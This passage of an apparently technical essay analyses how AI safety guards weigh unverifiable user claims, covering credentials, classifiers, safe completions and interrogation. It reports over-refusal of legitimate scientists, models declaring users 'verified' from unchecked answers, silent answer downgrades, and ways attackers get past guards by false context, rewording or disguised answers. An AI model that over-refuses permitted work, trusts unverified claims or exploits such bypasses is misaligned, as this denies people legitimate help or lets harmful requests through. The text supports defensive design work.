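The other results showed a less complete separation between experts and laypeople. On a set of legal questions, GPT-4o again refused every layperson but answered only 84.8% of the experts' questions. GPT-4.1-mini refused only 63.8% of laypeople's questions on the medical exam. The legal and medical questions were also stand-ins for dangerous topics, because the models' terms of service prohibited training on hazardous material. Saha and colleagues tested assistants and did not compare them with guards.

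The protection depends heavily on the login. One attack got GPT-4o to answer 0.4% of the time in the layperson's role and 93.3% of the time in the expert's. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no protection once a password or key leaks.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Authorization*, put the user's permissions into the system prompt, where the user can't edit them, and trained small open models to reason about them. Before answering, the model writes out which permissions the request requires ($C_{\text{req}}$), which ones the user has ($C_u$) and whether

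$$C_{\text{req}} \subseteq C_u$$

which means that the user has every permission the request requires. The training data included people with a valid permission of the wrong kind, as when a verified nurse asks for exploit code. Some accuracy was lost along the way. On a reading-comprehension benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B got 86.1% of authorized questions right, compared with 89.5% after ordinary fine-tuning.

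A reasoning guard could work the same way, and it would no longer have to guess whether the user is a nurse. It would still have to work out from the text which permission a request requires. An attacker with a low-level credential could try to make a dangerous request look like one the credential covers.

### Why a model can't issue the credential itself

Good answers to a guard's follow-up questions are some evidence of expertise, but they don't verify who someone is. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (September 2026), Abbas and Xu told five assistants that the user was one of their developers. All five replied that they couldn't confirm this. Abbas and Xu then asked each assistant to devise a test that only a real developer would pass.

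Claude refused because it had no way to check the answers. ChatGPT asked some questions but maintained that correct answers could show only knowledge, not identity. Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote technical questions, graded the answers and declared the user verified. Llama 3.2 also accepted the user as its developer. The researchers had prepared the answers from public documentation and general engineering knowledge, without using the tested models. Mistral asked about undisclosed datasets and private deployment details, though it had no record to check the answers against.

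The new status brought no extra privileges. Qwen and Mistral responded that it changed neither their safety rules nor the user's access, and Llama still refused to reveal server names and passwords. Qwen's and Mistral's descriptions of what they would do are weaker evidence than their responses to actual restricted requests would be. With five models and a single scenario, the study shows that this failure exists but not how common it is.

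Abbas and Xu worry most about how the verdict is used later. An agent might save a note that the user is a verified developer, and another program might later treat the note as an established fact and unlock a tool. They recommend that any record of a user's role include its issuer, level of assurance and expiry date, and that model-generated text be unable to create or upgrade those fields. A guard following this advice would treat "verified" in a conversation summary as an unverified claim unless a separate system put it there.

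### When the operator vouches for its users

Operator context is stronger evidence than a claim typed by a user, but weaker than a checked credential. When a hospital states in its instructions that all users are clinical staff, the guard can reliably attribute that statement to the hospital, but whether it is true depends on how the hospital controls access.

If staff reach the assistant through the hospital's own login, the operator's statement about its users is about as reliable as the hospital's personnel records. If the operator runs a public website "for nurses" with open registration, attackers will sign up there. Both operators can send the guard the same sentence, so the guard can't tell them apart by text alone, just as it can't tell apart users who send identical text. The guard could distinguish the operators only if the AI company had looked into how each one checks its users.

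Anthropic and OpenAI currently extend little trust of this kind in cybersecurity. An approved security firm needs separate approval from Anthropic before it uses the program for customers. It can then offer a service in which its own staff operate Claude and review the results, or a defensive product whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI bars approved organizations from passing Daybreak access on to customers, and refers those that want to build such services to a partner program.

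Yet both companies accept an organization's word about its own employees. Once Anthropic approves an organization, its administrators can add people without a new application, although in the two higher tiers those people must belong to the team named in the application. Applicants for those tiers also attest that they carry out background checks. Much of what Anthropic calls verified is therefore a statement by the employer, which has more to lose than an anonymous user. Under OpenAI's biology terms, false information on the form is a material breach, the organization must report suspected misuse within 24 hours, and most customers agree to cover OpenAI's liabilities if someone misuses their access.

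### Proving a fact without handing over the records

A nurse might reasonably object to giving a chatbot company a passport scan in order to ask about painkillers. Privacy-preserving credentials let someone prove one fact without revealing the documents behind it. Older systems work well for facts in fixed fields, such as whether a birth date makes someone over 18. *πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to facts that have to be established by reading documents.

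Their software runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that the machine's owner isn't supposed to be able to read or change. It logs in to sources such as a bank or hospital portal on the user's behalf and downloads the records. A language model reads them and answers a fixed question, and the system signs the answer to create a credential. Anyone who receives the credential can check the signature and see which sources and question produced the answer, without seeing the records. For the nurse, the source might be a hospital's payroll portal, though the researchers didn't build that example.

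Here too, a language model judges who someone is, but it reads records from authenticated sources, whereas Qwen in the developer test relied on the user's own answers. Breckenridge and colleagues assume that attackers have no physical access to the hardware, because known physical attacks can extract the keys that make its signatures trustworthy. A dishonest model provider could also hide private information in the wording of an answer, though limiting the allowed outputs reduces how much can leak.

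The scheme only issues credentials, so an AI company that wants to cut off an abuser without learning their name needs another system to handle revocation. Breckenridge and colleagues point to existing frameworks that support revocation and limits on use for anonymous credentials, and their credentials could work with one of those.

### Account history

The paper's main experiment is also relevant to account history. It used real Amazon purchase records to judge how much someone knew about a type of product. A cheater can't edit those records but can add to them by buying things, so faking expertise costs money. Even so, a simple attack with a modest budget shifted the score noticeably.

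An AI company has similar records of its own, such as how long an account has existed, who pays for it and whether earlier requests were flagged. The user can influence these records but can't rewrite them. They are weaker evidence than a credential because they show how someone has behaved, not who they are. They are still useful as a signal because an honest user builds up a history through ordinary use, while an attacker has to spend extra time and money to create one.

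Let $C$ be the cost of building a convincing history, $V_m$ the value of one harmful answer to the attacker, and $n$ the number of such answers they expect to get before the company closes the account. Faking the history is worthwhile if

$$C < nV_m$$

Fast detection makes history more informative because it lowers $n$. History works best against people who want many small harmful answers. It works worst against someone who needs one valuable answer, because no ban can come before the first request.

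Anthropic already considers outside history in its checks. A small penetration-testing firm without an established accreditation can qualify with a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and evidence of recent work. An attacker might easily arrange any one of these, but would need patience to produce all of them just to get past a guard.

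### What verification costs

Many of the people whom verification excludes are honest users with little institutional backing. Independent researchers and open-source maintainers can get Anthropic's Defense tier or Daybreak Blue, but access for offensive work is available only through an organization. OpenAI excludes anyone under 18 and requires individuals to have a paid plan and a hardware key, and Daybreak isn't available in every region. A student in a defense competition may be able to qualify alone, but one learning penetration testing would probably need a university that has already been through a review. In biology, OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the standard safeguards "can create high friction" for some researchers, but it offers its exemption to select institutions.

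Verification can also go wrong. After finding a technical error in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some Daybreak Blue users and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a security researcher reports being turned down after passing the identity check, although Anthropic's program had accepted them immediately. Support staff said they could do nothing. This is one person's account, but it fits OpenAI's stated policy that support cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it.

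Some people have good reasons not to identify themselves, such as a researcher investigating their own government's spyware. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that individuals have to pass a government ID check and the kind of identity screening that banks use. Anthropic also requires participants to let it retain their data to monitor for misuse, but exempts some organizations. An anonymous credential could remove the need for ID, but providers would still need to monitor what approved accounts do.

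Verified accounts are also more attractive to thieves because their users face weaker safeguards. The hardware keys and seven-day limits address this, but they inconvenience honest users. OpenAI makes anyone who recovers an account with a backup code wait 48 hours, and a user who loses every key and code may lose the account permanently.

A login can't detect a properly verified person with bad aims. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company doesn't expect its checks to prevent all misuse. Suppose one verified user in 10,000 is malicious. By the earlier rule, the guard should allow a request from this group as long as $H$ is below $9{,}999B$. That covers a great deal of security work. But when $H$ is a million times $B$, the expected harm from the rare malicious user outweighs the benefit to all the honest ones, so the guard has to block the request even for verified users.

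Confirming that a user is a real scientist doesn't rule out misuse either. Anthropic cut off several researchers in 2026 whose activity looked close to bioweapons work, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. They had got around geographic restrictions and hidden the purpose of their work, but Anthropic doesn't know whether they meant any harm. Anthropic had not verified these users, but a check of their profession would presumably have confirmed that they were researchers, and their behavior raised the alarm. OpenAI's biology terms allow for the same problem inside approved institutions by requiring them to name someone responsible for insider threats and for overseeing how their staff use the access.

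## What can a guard do when nothing can be verified?

Most chatbot users will never submit a license or passport scan, but a guard still has to decide whether to allow their requests. Without verified context, it can't tell a nurse from an impostor who writes the same words. Designers can still control how much an attacker gains by lying, and the designs below differ mainly in how they do that and in which honest users they disadvantage.

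### Severity limits

A severity limit is a level of harm above which a guard ignores unverified claims. The earlier inequality implies such a limit: if 2% of senders are malicious and the operator thinks no typed claim deserves a likelihood ratio above 3, then no claim should reverse a block once $H$ exceeds $147B$. Nobody can measure $H/B$ that precisely, so developers define the limit by categories of content instead of a number.

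Anthropic has documented this approach in the most detail. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start from two written lists in *Constitutional Classifiers*, one of harmful content and one of harmless content. They call the lists a constitution, a different document from Claude's constitution. The harmful list for chemical weapons covers obtaining, making and delivering the most tightly controlled chemicals. Its entries describe content and contain no exemption for chemists, so a user's profession doesn't affect whether a request falls under them.

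The harmless list includes ordinary chemistry, such as cleaning products and school experiments, and everyday tasks such as writing a movie review. It also includes harmful requests outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting money, because this classifier targets only harmful chemistry. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers for both lists. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples and adds known jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past safeguards. Anthropic fine-tunes one classifier on requests and another on answers, then picks the score thresholds that catch the most attacks while keeping false positives under fixed limits.

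Those limits explain a counterintuitive result. Sharma and colleagues retrained the classifiers without the examples from the harmless list, keeping only a general pool of benign text, and found that including the list improved robustness against attacks by over 40%. A classifier that has seen little harmless chemistry probably gives ordinary chemistry questions high scores. The designers then have to raise the threshold to avoid blocking honest users, which lets more attacks through. Describing legitimate requests in detail therefore helps stop attacks as well as making the system more convenient for honest users.

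To test an early version, Anthropic invited 405 people to find a single technique that would extract answers to ten forbidden questions, and offered up to $15,000 for success. About 183 actively participated, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a technique that drew out all ten answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. However, this version also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for practical use. A later version that covered chemical weapons and had a longer harmless list blocked over 95% of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the assistant alone. It raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points.

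Wrongful blocks fall more heavily on some users than that average suggests. The later classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science benchmark. On real users' chemistry questions, they blocked 3.4% in addition to the 3.6% that the assistant refused. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so some of them happen because the classifiers don't understand advanced chemistry. Better classifiers still can't avoid blocking every legitimate user, because a researcher who develops treatments for nerve agents may need exactly the information that the harmful list forbids.

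*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor. A very small classifier reads the assistant's internal activations during every exchange and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger one, which reads the request and the answer together. The researchers compared four designs by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning techniques that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

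| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Attack queries | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design, separate classifiers for request and answer | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, small classifier first | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

In about 1,736 hours of attacks on the final system, no technique got all eight answers with even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. The evidence that this system is more robust than the older design is suggestive but weak. With so few vulnerabilities found, two equally robust systems would show a gap at least this favorable about 15% of the time. Experts outside the bounty program did find universally effective techniques against the two-stage version, though they needed automated tools and a lot of effort.

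Cunningham and colleagues contrast the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Their rerun of the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%, so most of that improvement didn't come from the new architecture. A 0.05% rate across all traffic can still mean a high rate for a small group. If people in an affected field sent 1% of traffic and received every refusal, their rate would be 5%. The small classifier also flagged more benign scientific requests than the external classifiers did, which suggests that scientists receive a disproportionate share of refusals.

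Misleading text can still fool a guard that has a severity limit, because the guard must still decide whether a request falls in a forbidden category. The best attackers in the 2025 test mostly reworded harmful questions until they looked innocent, or got very long answers that happened to score well. Anthropic responds by setting the boundary well short of the real danger. A minor jailbreak then reaches only requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

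The same post shows that a wide margin also catches harmless requests. Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, so the bypass gave attackers little. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. That classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, including from programmers who made no claims to verify.

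### Judging the answer instead of the person

A guard or assistant can also control what an answer contains, regardless of who asked for it. OpenAI introduced safe-completion training with GPT-5 in August 2025. Earlier refusal training taught an assistant to decide from the request whether to answer. Safe-completion training rewards helpful answers that stay within the safety policy and penalizes serious violations more than minor ones. This encourages the assistant to answer the safe part of a request. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) groups this training with other output-focused methods, such as rewriting a harmful draft.

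If a novelist wants a poisoning scene, the assistant can supply the victim's symptoms, the doctors' confusion and the detective's reasoning, and the scene works without a dose. The assistant can tell someone worried about cleaning products which ones to keep apart, what the warning signs are and when to leave the room, without explaining how to produce a dangerous gas on purpose. Neither answer depends on who is asking, so users gain nothing by lying about who they are.

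Giving everyone the general part of an answer can be worth more than judging claims well. Suppose that, in the earlier group of 10,000 senders, 200 of them malicious, with $H = 50B$, the general part provides 70% of the benefit and 5% of the harm. Giving it to everyone then brings $6{,}860B$ of benefit and $500B$ of harm, a net gain of $6{,}360B$. Accepting the hospital claim gained $3{,}880B$, and that gain lasted only until attackers learned to make the same claim.

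But the 70% figure is invented, and it could be far too high for professionals. An emergency doctor treating an overdose already knows the general part and needs the number. A penetration tester has little use for a description of a weakness without a working way to test it. If the general part provides only 10% of the benefit, the net gain falls to $480B$. The partial answer is then close to a refusal, but may be harder to recognize as one.

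Training an assistant on the safety of its outputs evidently doesn't stop a user's claim from changing what it writes. In *Beyond Simulations*, the false claim about a presentation nearly doubled GPT-5's rate of harmful answers on eating disorders.

A separate classifier that reads only the answer removes that exposure. In Sharma and colleagues' system, the output classifier estimates after each token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. The system can't take back text the user has already seen, but in a test on 10,000 answers to attacks, it stopped too late only 117 times. On a sample of the human attackers' prompts, attacks succeeded about 14% of the time when the assistant's own training was the only defense. Adding the request classifier cut that to 2%, and adding the output classifier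 as well cut it to 0.5%.

An answer can be hard to interpret on its own. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get the assistant to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless to anyone who hadn't read the request. Their exchange classifier reads both, which makes disguise harder but also exposes the classifier to everything the user has written about themselves. They point out that adding a classifier that reads only the answer might let each catch what the other misses, but they chose the simpler design with only the exchange classifier.

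### Between a full answer and a refusal

Safe completions leave the compromise to the assistant, but a guard can also choose one if its labels go beyond "allowed" and "blocked". JudiAct, the guard that He and colleagues built, can take four actions: allow ordinary help, call for a warning or restriction, ask for a missing fact (which they call "review"), or refuse. In one of their examples, a user asks where the elevator is and attaches a photo showing flames, so the right response is a warning and directions for a safe evacuation. If the user asks whether to use an extinguisher with an illegible label, the guard should first ask what kind of extinguisher it is.

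Before choosing, JudiAct writes three short notes on what the input establishes, which condition the help depends on, and which rule applies. The note on facts must record whether something is observed, merely asserted, or unknown. A guard needs this distinction for context claims, because one that records "the user says they are a nurse" is less likely to reason as if the user were one.

On 2,371 test requests, JudiAct had an average F1 of 75.3% across the four actions. The general model it was built from scored 43.8%. Llama Guard 4 scored 34.5%, but it was designed for two labels and was bound to do badly at choosing among four. JudiAct was weakest on review, the action an unverified claim would most often call for, with an F1 of 61.3% on requests and 46.3% on answers.

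The benchmark contains pairs that differ in one respect, such as the image, the purpose of the request or a safety rule. When the rule changed, JudiAct scored 70.2% on a measure that combines the diagnosis with getting both members of a pair right, compared with 17.7% for a general model twice its size. JudiAct seems to use the rules it receives, unlike the judges in Alloula and colleagues' experiments, which mostly kept their verdicts when the policy changed. It still failed on most of the harder combinations, where the researchers crossed two images with two requests, and chose all four actions correctly in 49 of 120 groups.

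Good scores on changes of purpose wouldn't show that JudiAct resists lies. Human reviewers labeled each version from its own content, so a believable false purpose would presumably get the same label as a true one.

He and colleagues also measured the answers users would receive. Placing JudiAct in front of an assistant raised the average score over nine benchmarks from 72.3% to 78.9%. On the four that test helpfulness and sensitivity to context, the score rose from 67.2% to 69.8%. GuardReasoner-Omni, another guard tested, suppressed more harmful answers than JudiAct but lowered the score on those four to 47.8%. It had mostly become more reluctant, the same failure that Kanaan and colleagues' warning produced in Gemini.

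In these tests, "review" returned a standard request for clarification. Its usefulness depends on whether the user can reply with new evidence, such as a clearer photo of the extinguisher's label, or only with another unverified claim, such as a second sentence about being a nurse.

Anthropic's intermediate response is to send a request to a weaker model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and apparent attempts to copy the model's abilities, to Claude Opus 4.8. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology and chemistry requests now go to Opus 5, while requests about offensive hacking still go to Opus 4.8.

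Unlike the other designs, this one limits what an attacker can gain from a convincing story. The story might persuade the weaker model to help, but it can't make that model more capable. The protection depends on how much weaker that model is. Opus 4.8 was among the models that could identify the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report, so falling back to it might not have kept those vulnerabilities from an attacker. Anthropic aims only to withhold the abilities that are unique to its strongest models.

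The weaker model may answer a student's homework question just as well, but a drug developer can lose the abilities they wanted the stronger model for. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Requests for help with that kind of research look dangerous because part of the work is dangerous.

The checks also cover memory, files and search results, so text that users didn't write can trigger a switch. To disrupt coordinated attacks, Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model produces anything, including those flagged for biology. In Spence's terms, this puts a price on trying one story after another. Wrongly flagged biologists pay it too, although Anthropic limits the charge to the categories where it makes the fewest mistakes.

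Designers also have to decide whether to tell the user when a safeguard intervenes. At first, Fable 5 downgraded some requests about developing advanced AI models without notice. AI researchers objected, and Anthropic switched to visible fallbacks within days, as Fortune (2026) reported. In a statement reproduced on programmer Simon Willison's blog, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. It concluded that it had been wrong to make the safeguard invisible.

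An attacker who sees a notice learns that a story has failed and can try another. But without a notice, an honest user may rely on a worse answer and never find out why it was worse. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that even professional testers couldn't easily tell whether the full model or a lesser one was answering them.

### Asking questions

A guard can get better evidence by asking questions. *Moderation by Interrogation* (Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents Bot-Mod, a system that questions accounts about their intentions. The accounts belong to AI agents on a simulated version of Moltbook, a social network for bots, so the results apply to people only by analogy.

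Bot-Mod first reads an agent's post and assigns a probability to each of five purposes. One is honest participation, and the other four are hidden advertising, pushing a political line, extracting information and spam. It then asks up to three questions. One is about how the agent went about posting, another asks for details that someone could check, and the last states a suspicion about the agent's real goal and invites a correction. For each answer, a language model calculates how likely those words would be if an agent with each purpose had written them. The probability of purpose $t$ after answer $k$ is

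$$P_k(t) \propto P_{k-1}(t)\, \exp\!\big(\beta\,[\bar{\ell}_k(t) - \mu_k(t)]\big)$$

Here $\bar{\ell}_k(t)$ is the average log-probability per token of the answer under purpose $t$, $\mu_k(t)$ is its usual value for that kind of question, and $\beta$ sets how strongly each answer counts. This is Bayes' rule again, with whole answers as the evidence. An answer is evidence of honest participation if an honest participant would be unusually likely to write it, whether or not it sounds innocent.

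Asking questions raised Bot-Mod's combined score for detecting malice and naming the agent's purpose from 0.610 to 0.736. In communities like those used for calibration, Bot-Mod caught 67.2% of malicious agents when it asked questions, but the questions also raised the share of honest agents it wrongly flagged from 6.6% to 9.1%. In unfamiliar communities, they lowered that share from 12.2% to 7.0%.

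About 90.9% of honest agents and 32.8% of malicious ones passed the interrogation, so passing has a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 in favor of honesty. That is roughly as strong as the evidence from the hospital claim before attackers learned to make it. It would be enough for a borderline request but far too little for the earlier case with $H = 1000B$, which requires a ratio above 20.

Al-Lawati and colleagues also told malicious agents in advance to act benign if a moderator questioned them. Bot-Mod's detection rate rose slightly, from 67.2% to 70.6%, apparently because suddenly acting innocent doesn't look like ordinary participation. The detection rate of a version in which a language model simply judged the answers fell from 63.9% to 52.6%. A guard that questions agents and accepts their answers as true may be easier to fool than its designers expect.

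The agents were only mildly prepared, however. They ran on small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and improvised from a single instruction. They didn't see the questions in advance, practice their answers or learn from earlier failures. Real attackers could do all of that, and Bot-Mod has only 12 questions.

Suppose a guard asks three questions about hospital work, and each good answer has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the answers are independent, the combined ratio is 27, which is enough even for the case that requires more than 20. If preparation lowers each ratio to 1.5, the combined ratio is about 3.4. Assuming independence is also optimistic, because a chatbot that can answer the first question convincingly can probably answer the other two.

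The request for checkable details was the least useful of Bot-Mod's questions, and leaving it out made no clear difference. That may be because Bot-Mod scores only the wording of the answer and doesn't look anything up. A guard that looked up a thread or link cited in the answer would have evidence that a well-rehearsed answer alone couldn't supply.

Questioning people has drawbacks that the simulation doesn't capture. A score based on how typical an answer sounds could penalize a nurse who writes in a second language or works somewhere unusual. Bot-Mod asked 2.85 questions on average, which is a lot for someone who only wants to know the maximum dose of a painkiller. Asking only about facts that change the right answer, such as liver disease, may work better.

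### Scoring a request with and without its claim

In the designs so far, a claim's influence on the guard's score is a by-product of training. An operator could limit this influence directly by having the guard score each request twice, once with the claim and once without, and capping the difference between the two scores. This is a proposal that none of the systems above uses.

Let $o_0$ be the odds that a request is harmful according to the guard when it reads the request without the claim, and $o_1$ the odds when it reads the full message. If the operator decides that no unverified claim may cut the odds by more than a factor of $c$, the final odds are

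$$o = \max\left(o_1, \frac{o_0}{c}\right)$$

The table shows three invented requests with $c = 3$ and a guard that blocks at a probability of 0.5. All three users claim to work in a hospital.

| Request | Without the claim | With the claim | After the cap | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum daily dose of a painkiller | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.33 | Allow |
| Toxic dose by body weight, for overdose triage | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.57 | Block |
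| Poisoning someone without leaving traces | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.86 | Block |

Without the cap, the guard would allow all three. With it, a claim can release only requests that score below 0.75 on their own. The poisoning request stays blocked however good the story is, and no one has to decide whether the story is true. The operator can tighten the cap as the possible harm grows. Setting $c = 1$ amounts to a severity limit, because a claim then can't help at all.

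The cap can hurt honest users, as the triage request shows. The user may well be a doctor with an urgent reason to ask, in which case the cap overrides a guard that had correctly believed them. The cap also does not help the guard tell true claims from false ones. Where honest and malicious users write alike, it can lower the false-claim flip rate only by lowering the true-claim flip rate too.

Removing the claim could be the hardest step in practice. A sentence about working in a hospital is easy to remove, but a crime novel's plot may run through the whole request, and removing it can change what the user is asking for. Campbell and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a language model to remove authorization signals from prompts. The guard would also have to keep facts that change the right answer, such as liver disease. An attacker could look for claims that the software doesn't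 recognize as claims, or word the request so mildly that it scores low without any claim.

The cap also needs scores between 0 and 1 that reflect the guard's uncertainty. If a reasoning guard is overconfident and gives a borderline bare request a score of 0.999, it would keep blocking that request under any modest cap.

A fair test could use matched requests with true and false claims and record both flip rates at several values of the cap $c$. Zhou and colleagues' experiment supplies the false-claim half, since it ran the same harmful answers through Llama Guard 4 with and without a false context. With the guard's scores as well as its labels, a developer could calculate how many of the resulting errors a given cap would have prevented. The test would also need honest requests that the guard blocks without context but allows with a true claim, to count how many the same cap would block again.
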